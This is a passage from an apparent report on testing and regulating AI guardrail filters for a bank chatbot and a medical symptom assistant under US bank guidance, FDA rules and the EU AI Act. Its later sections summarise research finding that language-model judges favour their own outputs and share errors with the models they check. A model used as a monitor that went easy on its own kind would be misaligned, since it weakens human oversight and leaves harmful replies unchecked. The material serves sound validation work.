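How much scrutiny an in-scope filter needs depends on its materiality, which combines its purpose (the nature and importance of its job) with its exposure (how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions). A bank can sometimes measure exposure, for example by the size of the portfolio that a model affects. The agencies generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than other models.

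The investment-advice filter is meant to keep the bank within the rules on regulated advice, so its purpose alone suggests high materiality. The filter has no portfolio to use as a measure of exposure, but the bank could count the improper replies that reach customers. A 10% miss rate would let through 10 improper replies a day, or 3,650 a year, and the bank could estimate the cost of compensating customers who acted on them.

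An off-topic filter that stops the same chatbot from writing Python code could be immaterial even if it used the same architecture and generator. The bank may only need to identify such a model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

Each bank makes this classification itself, so it may choose the answer that suits it. A bank might call its advice filter immaterial because the chatbot already tells customers that it does not give advice. This would be a weak argument, since the bank added the filter in case the chatbot gave advice anyway. Classifications can also go out of date. The agencies warn that even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. This would happen if a bank began to rely on an off-topic filter to catch investment advice.

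### What examiners can ask about generative filters

Examiners can still ask about a judge model that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on November 4 as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework to help the agency's examiners review banks' use of AI, including in customer service. Citing a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". According to a footnote, the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the principles in Bulletin 2026-13 already apply to other AI systems.

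The framework has sixteen components, including testing, privacy and vendor risk. It lets a bank classify risk by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and how much agency the system has, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. An examiner who reviews a bank's chatbot this way would treat its filter as a control on the chatbot. SR 26-2 covers the filter only if it is a classifier, but a customer gets the same improper advice when the filter fails, whether it is a keyword list, a classifier or a judge.

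Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists reversibility, customer impact and autonomy among the factors a bank could consider. The advice filter would rate as serious on all three, because a customer may have bought the fund before the bank notices the mistake, and no employee sees the reply first. Checking 100,000 replies a day at a minute each would take about 208 people working eight-hour shifts. The bank could realistically offer only a lighter form of oversight that the framework also describes, in which people monitor the system and can intervene in practice. According to the summary, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to each use.

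The OCC does not present any of this as an expectation for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it does not expect them to assess themselves against the framework. However, banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it lacks the legal force of a rule, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). A bank that expects questions about its chatbot's filter therefore has good reason to keep test results ready.

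State-chartered banks also answer to state examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On September 16, 2026, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published the AI Supervisory Framework, a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. CSBS (2026) intends the framework for state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies.

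Unlike SR 26-2, the state framework covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). A state examiner could therefore use it to ask about a judge model as well as a classifier. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that, by mid-November, states were making AI oversight part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks document their use of AI.

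Federal guidance on generative AI may still come. In April the three agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. A request for information only collects views, so any new guidance would come later.

Footnote 3 has no effect outside the US. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has its own document on model risk, SS1/23, and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions has E-23. A bank that operates under either regulator would have to check whether that regulator's document covers a filter, even if SR 26-2 does not.

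### The dispute over the exclusion

Supervisors and their critics disagree about whether leaving generative AI out of the guidance helps banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that supervisory guidance "should not be a barrier" to new tools, in a speech quoted in Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She also favours lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). Regulators have signalled that generative and agentic AI are advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, according to Stanley's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026).

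Stanley thinks banks still have to face the risks. Footnote 3 supports this, because it leaves excluded tools to a bank's own risk management. American Banker's opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. A customer who loses money on a chatbot's advice can sue regardless of which filters count as models.

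Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to reverse the federal approach, which in 2026 excluded agentic AI from the guidance. Examiners may not need new rules to act. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that they already have some of the tools they need to make sure these systems operate safely.

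For guardrails, the critics have the better case. The exclusion gives a bank little extra freedom, because supervisors would not have criticized it for departing from SR 26-2 anyway, and the bank loses an agreed description of adequate testing for its judge model. The exclusion also creates a bad incentive, since a bank could avoid validating its filter under SR 26-2 by replacing a trained classifier with a prompted judge. The judge might well be the worse filter, as GPT-5.2 was in the off-topic test by Lakara and colleagues. A bank can avoid this problem by testing both kinds of filter according to the principles of SR 26-2, which footnote 3 does not prevent.

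## When medical device rules and the EU AI Act apply to a guardrail

US device law applies to software based on what it is for, not how it works. The maker of the symptom assistant therefore cannot avoid that law by replacing its classifier with a keyword list, although a bank could avoid SR 26-2 that way. The EU AI Act covers only software that counts as AI, and whether its strictest duties apply depends on the software's purpose or the product that contains it.

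### Part of a device, seldom a device itself

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device mainly by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The maker's claims are usually the best evidence of that use. The FDA does not regulate a technology as a device just because it includes AI, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

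An assistant that tells patients what to do about their symptoms has a medical purpose, and its emergency filter is part of the product. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) distinguishes between a model (a mathematical construct that makes a prediction from new data), a function (a distinct purpose of the product) and the whole device. Here the model is the classifier that scores each message, and the device is the finished assistant. The function is less clear, because the maker could describe one function, advice on symptoms, with the filter as a safeguard inside it, or could treat recognizing emergencies as a separate function. The FDA would review the filter as part of the assistant either way, but a maker that listed emergency recognition separately would have more reason to report the filter's own miss rate.

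A keyword list would also be part of the device. It contains no model as the draft defines the term, so AI-specific advice would not apply to it, but the maker would still have to show that it works.

A device maker that buys its filter from a vendor is still responsible for testing it. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, the FDA expects a manufacturer to evaluate the finished device rather than the general-purpose language model inside. The same reasoning applies to a purchased filter. If the vendor advertised the filter as a way to detect heart attacks from patients' messages, that medical claim could make the filter itself a medical device. A vendor that sells a general filter for abusive language makes no such claim, even if a hospital buys it.

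### The filter as a risk control

Device makers usually base their safety analysis on ISO 14971, an international risk management standard. Under it, they evaluate both the probability and the severity of harm (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The maker identifies a hazard and the events that could make it cause injury, chooses a control, and shows that the control works.

One hazard of the symptom assistant is false reassurance. For example, a patient types that her chest pain has spread to her arm, the assistant suggests rest and an antacid, and she stays at home with a heart attack. ISO 14971 ranks a safer design above an added safeguard, and an added safeguard above a warning. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy Innolitics, gives an example of a safer design. UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses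 a language model for conversation around a fixed protocol. The symptom assistant's emergency filter is an added safeguard, and a line on the screen saying that the app does not replace a doctor is a warning.

The maker has to verify that the control is in place in the finished product and that it reduces the risk. To check the first, the maker could send flagged messages through the app and confirm that the assistant stops, even when the filter responds slowly or crashes. Test scores like those in *BARRED* are only partial evidence that the control reduces the risk, and they don't show that it is in place.

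Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of which contain signs of an emergency. Without a filter, it would wrongly give routine advice in response to 20 of those 100. A filter with a 10% miss rate would reduce the 20 to 2 if its misses were spread evenly. But if all ten of its misses fell among those 20, then 10 patients a day would still get routine advice. The filter's miss rate is the same in both cases, so the maker has to test the filter and the assistant together to tell which case applies. Overlap is a particular worry when a guardrail is trained on synthetic data, because if the generator is the same model as the assistant, or a close relative, both may fail to recognise a heart attack that a patient describes as indigestion.

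ISO 14971 also requires the maker to consider whether a control creates new risks. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the filter would send 198 people a day to urgent care unnecessarily, along with the 90 it flagged correctly, and some of the 198 would learn to ignore its warnings.

### The legal force of the FDA's texts

A company generally needs the FDA's authorisation before selling a device that poses more than minor risks. The agency can therefore keep the assistant off the market until the evidence is good enough, whereas US bank supervisors do not approve a bank's filter before launch.

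The FDA's detailed advice on AI has much less legal force. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends what an application for an AI-enabled device should contain, including risk assessment, data and validation. The draft is marked "not for implementation", and even a final version would contain only recommendations. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list from the FDA's device centre, made finishing the guidance a second-tier priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026, with the guidance still a draft, the FDA moved it to the top tier for the next twelve months, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. A maker would still be unwise to ignore the draft, because the FDA based it on experience of reviewing AI-enabled devices.

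Many devices get clearance through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the draft, an AI-enabled device can be equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Suppose an older symptom checker spots emergencies with a fixed questionnaire, and a new one uses a classifier trained on generated messages. The FDA might well ask whether those messages resemble what patients type, a question that doesn't arise for the questionnaire. The maker might then have to use a different, often slower route for novel devices.

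The FDA's TEMPO pilot also lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that the pilot includes generative AI products. For a developer with only synthetic messages, collecting real ones through the pilot could be more useful than generating more synthetic ones.

### Decision-support software for professionals

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a device. The FDA explained how it interprets that exclusion in revised guidance in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers, among other things, whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgement and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

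The exclusion does not cover the symptom assistant, because its users are patients. A version for nurses would be more likely to qualify. If the filter showed a nurse the patient's message, highlighted the words about chest pain and cited the clinical guideline behind its suggestion, the nurse could check all of that and disagree. A small classifier that returned only a score of 0.93 would give the nurse nothing to review, so a language model acting as judge might fit the exclusion more easily, because it can return its reasons. But those reasons are not always the real basis for its verdict, and a nurse with fifty messages waiting may not have time to question them.

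### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which has even less force than a draft. The FDA states that the paper proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations for evidence and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Unlike SR 26-2, it is specifically about generative AI, so a generative assistant's filter falls within the discussion even if the filter itself is an ordinary classifier.

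The FDA places each device function on a grid. One axis is how active the function is, from giving non-directive information, through directing someone to act and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other is how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, the paper gives advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy as an example of low risk, and advice on whether to go to hospital for chest pain as an example of high risk. The emergency filter therefore belongs near the severe end of the harm axis, although it only triggers a message. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make that message less directive. The FDA is also considering whether to treat functions for patients as riskier, because patients are less able to judge an answer.

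Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, since errors are more likely to cause harm when software acts with less oversight. The match is loose because the activity axis reflects how likely a wrong output is to do harm before anyone corrects it, but not how often the output is wrong. A filter that misses 1% of emergencies has the same position on the grid as one that misses 30%. For the same reason, adding a guardrail would not move the assistant to a safer part of the grid, and the maker would have to show the benefit in tests.

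Those tests would follow a "competency-based" approach, modelled on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. The maker would first run the device through benchmarks, then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, which could range from a study of past patient messages to a prospective clinical study. Two of the ten benchmark elements that Innolitics lists describe a guardrail's work closely:

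- Recognition and escalation of emergencies covers how soon the device reacts as a conversation develops, and counts both too little and too much escalation as failures.
- Scope maintenance covers prompt injection, emotional manipulation and gradual drift into forbidden subjects, and counts excessive refusal as a failure.

These elements would expose weaknesses that many published guardrail tests cannot. A filter that flagged everything would fail here, although it would have caught every harmful prompt used by Chua and colleagues. A filter trained on single generated messages might also fail if a patient mentioned an aching arm and then, five messages later, sweating and nausea.

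The benchmarks would apply to the finished device as patients use it, rather than to an "isolated subcomponent", a phrase quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. WSGR, a law firm, lists guardrails among the parts that affect a device's performance, along with prompts, workflow and the user interface. A separate score for the guardrail would still help with the risk analysis, but it could not replace a test of the whole device.

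According to WSGR, the FDA suggests in the paper that synthetic data, simulations and virtual patients could support standardised testing, and asks how device makers should account for differences between synthetic and real data. The agency offers no method for measuring this distribution gap. It also raises the idea of a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a general-purpose model could give the FDA confidential details of training data and guardrails for device makers to cite. A vendor that will not show customers how it trained a filter might accept such an arrangement if the FDA extended it to filters.

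The most contested proposal is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a premarket study measures one version of a model on one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, who would save money under such a policy. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. For the emergency filter, the trade makes more sense for false alarms than for misses. A patient sent to hospital unnecessarily may well complain, but the maker may never hear about one who was falsely reassured, and even if it did, it would be too late to help that patient.

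Covington points out that the paper does not settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Lenz adds that it does not explain how to derive the criteria for passing a test. So the maker of the emergency filter still has to decide what miss rate is low enough and defend that choice.

### When the EU AI Act makes a guardrail high-risk

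The AI Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. This includes classifiers and language models acting as judges, but not handwritten keyword lists. The Act's heaviest duties, such as those on risk management, data quality and documentation, apply to "high-risk" systems.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) or another listed safety law, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The MDR puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and in class III if those decisions could cause death. All of these classes require outside assessment. The symptom assistant therefore meets both conditions, and the high-risk duties cover all of it, including the filter.

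The "safety component" question matters more when the filter is the only AI in the product. Suppose a symptom checker uses a fixed questionnaire but also has a free-text box, which a classifier scans for emergencies. The amended Act, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The classifier fits both descriptions. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments exempt functions that only assist users or optimise performance, provided that a failure poses no health or safety risk. That might exempt a filter that keeps the checker on topic, but probably not one that looks for heart attacks.

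*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made these amendments and postponed the main deadlines. It entered into force on July 27, 2026.

| Rule | How it could affect a guardrail | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | A provider may break the ban if such output is foreseeable and its safeguards are inadequate | December 2, 2026 |
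| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and employment | The duties cover a filter that is part of such a system | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under listed safety laws, including the MDR | The duties cover the symptom assistant and its emergency filter | August 2, 2028 |

The ban deals with guardrails most directly. According to Cooley, a provider may not sell a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate the forbidden material unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safety measures that reliably prevent this. Whether the product is legal can therefore depend on how well its filter works, although the quoted words don't set a maximum miss rate.

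The bank's investment-advice filter is unlikely to be high-risk. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but this filter only blocks investment tips. It is also not a safety component, because losing money on a fund does not endanger health or property.

Before 2028 the symptom assistant must still comply with the MDR, which has its own risk management requirements, so the later date does not postpone the need to prove that the filter works. The AI Act's additional duties may also shrink. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify which requirements it will limit for certain high-risk systems, without lowering the overall level of protection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* describes this relief, which is much narrower than the exemption for machinery, as a way to reduce overlap between the Act and the device rules.

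A maker also has few standards to work from. A system that complies with an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, but by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). An assistant on the market before August 2028 can avoid the new duties until its design changes materially, so a maker who replaces the filter's classifier after that date could lose the exemption.

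### The same filter in a wellness app

The same classifier might instead be used in an app that gives tips on sleep and exercise. US law excludes software that supports a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device if the software is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature for personalised wellness recommendations in 2024 and said the feature needed no premarket submission.

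Some users of the wellness app will mention chest pain anyway. The app could answer every mention of a symptom with the same notice that it cannot give medical advice and that anyone who feels seriously ill should call an ambulance. The maker would then have a good argument that the filter only keeps the app to its purpose. But if the classifier picks out messages that suggest a heart attack and tells those users to go to hospital, it is sorting people by how ill they seem, which is hard to describe as unrelated to disease. The FDA could treat that function as a device, whatever the rest of the app does. The discussion paper does not settle the matter.

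This uncertainty gives the maker a reason to leave the emergency filter out, because the app would then look less like a medical device. Without the filter, a user with chest pain might get breathing exercises. The FDA could remove the incentive by announcing that it will not enforce device requirements against a simple emergency redirect in a wellness app, as long as the maker does not advertise the redirect as a way to detect disease.

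In the EU, software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device under the MDR. The safety-component rule covers only components of products regulated by a listed safety law, so it does not apply here, even though the filter performs the same safety function as before. The Act's high-risk rules could still apply through Annex III, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" next to systems that sort emergency calls and dispatch ambulances. The entry probably concerns decisions about who gets help first, which the app does not make, but a maker could read it more broadly. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The maker would need to check the final version before December 2027.

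## Independence of the reviewers and of the test data

Independence can refer to the people who judge a guardrail or to the messages they test it on. US bank supervisors have written mostly about the people, and the FDA mostly about the data. A guardrail trained on synthetic data needs both kinds, because a reviewer with no ties to the developers will still get a misleading result if she tests it on more text from the generator that produced its training data.

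### Who may challenge the model

Bank supervisors want models to face "effective challenge", criticism from people who can find faults and get them fixed. Under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011), this depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. Validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes. They should have explicit authority to challenge the developers, and banks could tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

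SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge but drops much of this detail. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies still want experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to bring about change. However, the quality of a validation now depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". SR 26-2 also omits the advice on pay and the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year.

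The written guidance has changed less than it seems, because the 2011 version already held that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes" and let developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and added tests. But examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, according to Davis Polk's *Key changes under the federal banking agencies’ revised model risk management guidance* (2026). A bank therefore had good reason to keep its validators in a separate department, whether or not the separation improved their work.

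Suppose the bank's chatbot team builds the investment-advice filter and a colleague two desks away checks it. Under SR 26-2 her position does not disqualify her, and it matters more whether she can delay a launch and has ever done so. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that a bank could show its validators' influence by citing cases in which a review changed a model. If she has approved twenty filters without changing any, an examiner might reasonably doubt that she is challenging the team's work.

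She may also lack half of the necessary expertise. People who understand classifiers seldom know exactly where general guidance ends and regulated advice begins, and compliance officers seldom know how a threshold affects the miss rate, so the review probably needs both a classifier expert and a compliance officer.

The managers who run the chatbot are useful critics too, but their criticism will be one-sided. The 2011 guidance warns that users of a model are less likely to challenge results that suit them. The managers will hear from customers whose fair questions went unanswered, but not from a customer who was pleased to get a tip about a fund that the filter should have blocked. So they will tend to press for a looser threshold and to think well of a filter that misses a lot.

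SR 26-2 describes effective challenge as the work of "individuals", so on a plain reading, a language model cannot be the reviewer. An AI critic can still supply evidence for a human reviewer to weigh. The two judges in *BARRED* therefore count as part of the development process, however strict their instructions.

Other supervisors put more weight on independence. The OCC (2026) suggests in its November framework for examiners that AI uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation". This could apply to a judge model that SR 26-2 leaves out. In the UK, independent validation is one of the five principles in SS1/23, which has applied since May 2024, mainly to banks permitted to calculate capital with their own models. Under Canada's E-23, which covers AI and machine learning and takes effect in May 2027, a model's reviewers should be independent of its developers.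 A bank that also operates in London or Toronto may therefore need a reviewer from outside the chatbot team.

The maker of the symptom assistant has less need for a separate department, since FDA staff would examine the evidence before the product went on sale. But they can examine only what the maker gives them, so the FDA's advice focuses on where the test data come from.

### Test data the developers never saw

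The FDA recommends in its January 2025 draft that test data be sequestered, so that developers cannot access them at any stage of development. The maker should describe the controls that ensure this and justify why the test is a robust external validation. The test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data. One site is generally not enough to represent the intended patients, and the draft gives at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be appropriate.

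Testing on data from different sites than the training data matters because a model can learn the wrong thing and still score well. In the FDA's example, every picture of a melanoma in a set of skin photographs includes a ruler, so a model trained on them may learn to detect rulers instead of melanomas. If the test photographs come from the same clinic, they will include the rulers too, and the model will still score very well.

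If only the violations in a guardrail's training data are machine-written, as in the training set for *Fence*, the guardrail can learn to detect machine-written prose instead of violations. A test set built the same way would hide this problem, because the guardrail could score well by using the same shortcut.

Sequestration also rules out adjusting the filter after seeing its test results. The FDA wants the maker to fix the study plan in advance and explain any difference between the tested and marketed versions. The threshold is part of the filter, so a developer who tries five thresholds on the test set and reports the best one has used the test set for tuning. Under the FDA's draft, the 95% block rate that Sharma and colleagues reported would count as a development result, because the same attacks had helped set the thresholds.

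The people who decide the right answers also need to be masked, so they should read each reply without seeing the filter's score. If the bank's compliance staff can see that the filter gave a reply 0.97, some of them will convince themselves that it contains a violation.

Removing hard cases from a test can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The FDA's draft describes two hypothetical skin-disease apps with identical diagnostic models. One rejects more photographs as "low quality" and appears more accurate, because many of those photographs are just hard to diagnose. The draft recommends examining the rejected cases and recalculating the results as if the model had failed on all of them.

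The same thing can happen when AI judges screen generated test items. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 violations, the judges reject 150 as doubtful, and the filter catches 833 of the remaining 850, a catch rate of 98%. If all 150 were real violations that the filter would have missed, the rate would be 83.3%. Many of the 150 were probably mislabelled, so the true rate is somewhere between the two, and a person could find it by reading the rejected items.

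The Federal Reserve and OCC applied the same principle to bank models in 2011, when they wrote that results on holdout samples (data set aside during development) "are not substitutes for back-testing". Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period outside the development data. By that standard, the F1 score of 0.99 that Chua and colleagues reported on held-out pairs is evidence from development. SR 26-2 does not repeat the warning, but its outcomes analysis still depends on real-world outcomes, which do not include labels from a generator.

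### What a different site means for generated text

All the text from one generator is best treated as data from one site. A hospital counts as a site because its patients, equipment and habits differ from those of other hospitals. Generators similarly differ in the phrases they use most, the customer questions they produce and how they apply the policy. If a fifth of one generator's text is set aside for testing, the test data therefore still comes from the same site as the training data.

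A developer can move further away in several ways:

| Source of the test messages | What they may still share with the training set | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator, same prompts | Everything except the individual messages | Any form of violation that the generator never writes |
| Same generator, new prompts | The model's habits and its reading of the policy | Phrasings that the model avoids |
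| A generator from another model family | Similar underlying training text, and often the same list of topics | Blind spots common to language models |
| People asked to write violations | The developers' idea of what a violation is | Violations that nobody would think to write |
| Real messages from service | Little, unless the same logs supplied the seeds | Later changes, and violations too rare to appear in the sample |

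In tests by Chua and colleagues, changing the model family raised the cross-encoder's miss rate from about 1% to 6%.

Having people write the test messages is a bigger step towards independence. Cunningham and colleagues ran a test only on new attackers, which is close to the FDA's idea of a separate site. Splitting by person is better than splitting all the messages at random, since one attacker's fifty attempts may be variations on a single trick. But people who try to break a policy differ from people who break it by accident. An attacker might ask a symptom assistant to play a doctor in a film, while a patient having a heart attack might write that his indigestion is bad tonight.

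Whose writing counts as realistic depends on what the filter reads. The symptom assistant's filter reads patients' messages, so the maker could follow the FDA's advice literally and collect messages from three health systems, including a rural one. The bank's filter reads replies from the bank's own chatbot, so the replies that chatbot generates to real customer questions would be more realistic than a compliance officer's invented examples of improper advice. Before launch, the bank doesn't have those customer questions.

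The test labels have to be independent too. Suppose the model that labelled the training set labels "many people in their thirties choose a global fund" as general information, but the bank's lawyers consider it advice. If the same model labels the test set, the test will count the filter as correct each time it lets the sentence through. Test text from a new author doesn't help unless somebody who knows the policy labels it.

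A bank with no external test data may still be able to launch. SR 26-2 accepts that circumstances such as an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before it has finished validating it. The bank should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and add controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. For example, the bank could first use the investment-advice filter on a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours and lost cards.

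### How a missing form hides in the score

Suppose 10% of real violations at the bank are anecdotes, which the generator never writes, such as "A customer in your position moved her savings into the global fund last year and has been very happy." Suppose also that the filter catches 98% of the other violations but only 20% of the anecdotes.

A test set from the same generator contains no stories, so the filter scores 98%. In real use it catches

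0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 20% = 88.2% + 2.0% = 90.2%.

The miss rate is 9.8%, not 2%. With 100 violations a day, about ten improper replies reach customers instead of two, and eight of the ten are stories.

Adding test items from the same generator would make matters worse in one respect. With 500 violations, the 95% margin of error around the 98% is about 1.2 percentage points. With 10,000 it shrinks to 0.3 points, and the developer becomes very confident of a number that is nearly eight points too high. (How many real examples a bank needs is a separate calculation.)

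A second generator helps only if it writes the missing form often enough for someone to notice. If stories make up 2% of the violations it writes, the filter scores 96.4% on its text, and most developers would not worry about a drop of 1.6 points. Seeing the results for stories separately would worry them more. The FDA's draft recommends that kind of breakdown for groups of patients, because good overall performance can hide poor performance in one group. For a guardrail, the equivalent groups are the forms that a violation can take, but a developer can only list the forms that somebody has thought of.

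The figures of 10% and 20% are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. If the missing form made up 30% of violations, the filter would catch only 74.6%. The same-generator test can't distinguish these cases because the filter scores 98% in all of them.

### Whether language models share errors

A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common.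 But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so a developer may not get an independent check by using a model from a second leading laboratory.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When language models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

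Models also favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and other models. GPT-4 picked out its own text 73.5% of the time without training for the task. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries more accurately, the models also favoured those summaries more strongly.

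*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to a guardrail developer's situation. The team trained small models on text from larger ones, then used the larger ones as judges. A judge tended to favour the small models trained on text it had generated. A developer who generates training data with one model and then uses the same model to grade the finished filter has much the same arrangement.

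None of these studies measured whether a model accepts its own wrong policy labels, and companies have since replaced most of the models tested. Grading a summary also involves taste, whereas a policy label is supposed to have a right answer. However, the debate in *BARRED* greatly improved accuracy on one task even though every debater was the same model, so a model can detect its own occasional mistakes, though perhaps not a misreading that all its copies share.

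If the model that checks labels shares mistakes with the model that generated them, many more wrong labels can remain. Suppose a generator mislabels 4% of its examples and a second model normally catches 90% of wrong labels. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 0.4% of the examples keep a wrong label. If the second model shares half of the generator's mistakes, it misses all of those (2% of the examples) and a tenth of the rest (0.2%), which leaves 2.2% mislabeled. The second model still looks worthwhile because it removes nearly half of the errors, but a developer who assumed the mistakes were unrelated would expect less than a fifth of the errors that remain.

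Validators often compare a model with a benchmark, an alternative model that does the same job. The bank might check how often its classifier agrees with a large language model acting as judge. The 2011 guidance treats close agreement as evidence in a model's favour, but warns banks not to take "a false degree of comfort" from it. If the judge comes from the same family as the model that generated the classifier's synthetic training data, the classifier has in effect learned to imitate the judge, and their agreement mostly shows that the training worked.

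### Mixed generators and human checks

Developers can answer that they don't have to rely on a single model. *SingGuard-NSFA* uses 74 generators, so no single one has much influence on the training set. For labels, Verga and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of three smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards models related to its members, and cost less than a seventh as much.

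A mixture of generators also helps less when the generators share errors. Suppose each of five generators has a 50% chance of never writing the story form. If they fail independently, all five leave it out only about 3% of the time, but if they fail for a common reason, the figure stays near 50%. They might all work from the same list of topics and examples, which a developer can fix by having different people write each generator's instructions. Safety training might also have made all of them reluctant to write persuasive financial advice, which is harder to fix.

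A person who reads generated examples can correct wrong labels, including those that come from a misreading shared by every model. But she is unlikely to notice a form of violation that the examples don't include. In *BARRED*, human checks of every synthetic test item did not close the gap with the human-curated items. Her time would probably be better spent writing violations before she has seen any generated ones, or reading real replies.

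There is a strong case for mixing generators in training. In testing, text from an unrelated generator works best as an inexpensive early warning. A big drop in the score is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a small drop is much less informative because both generators may have the same gap.

### When the vendor withholds code or data

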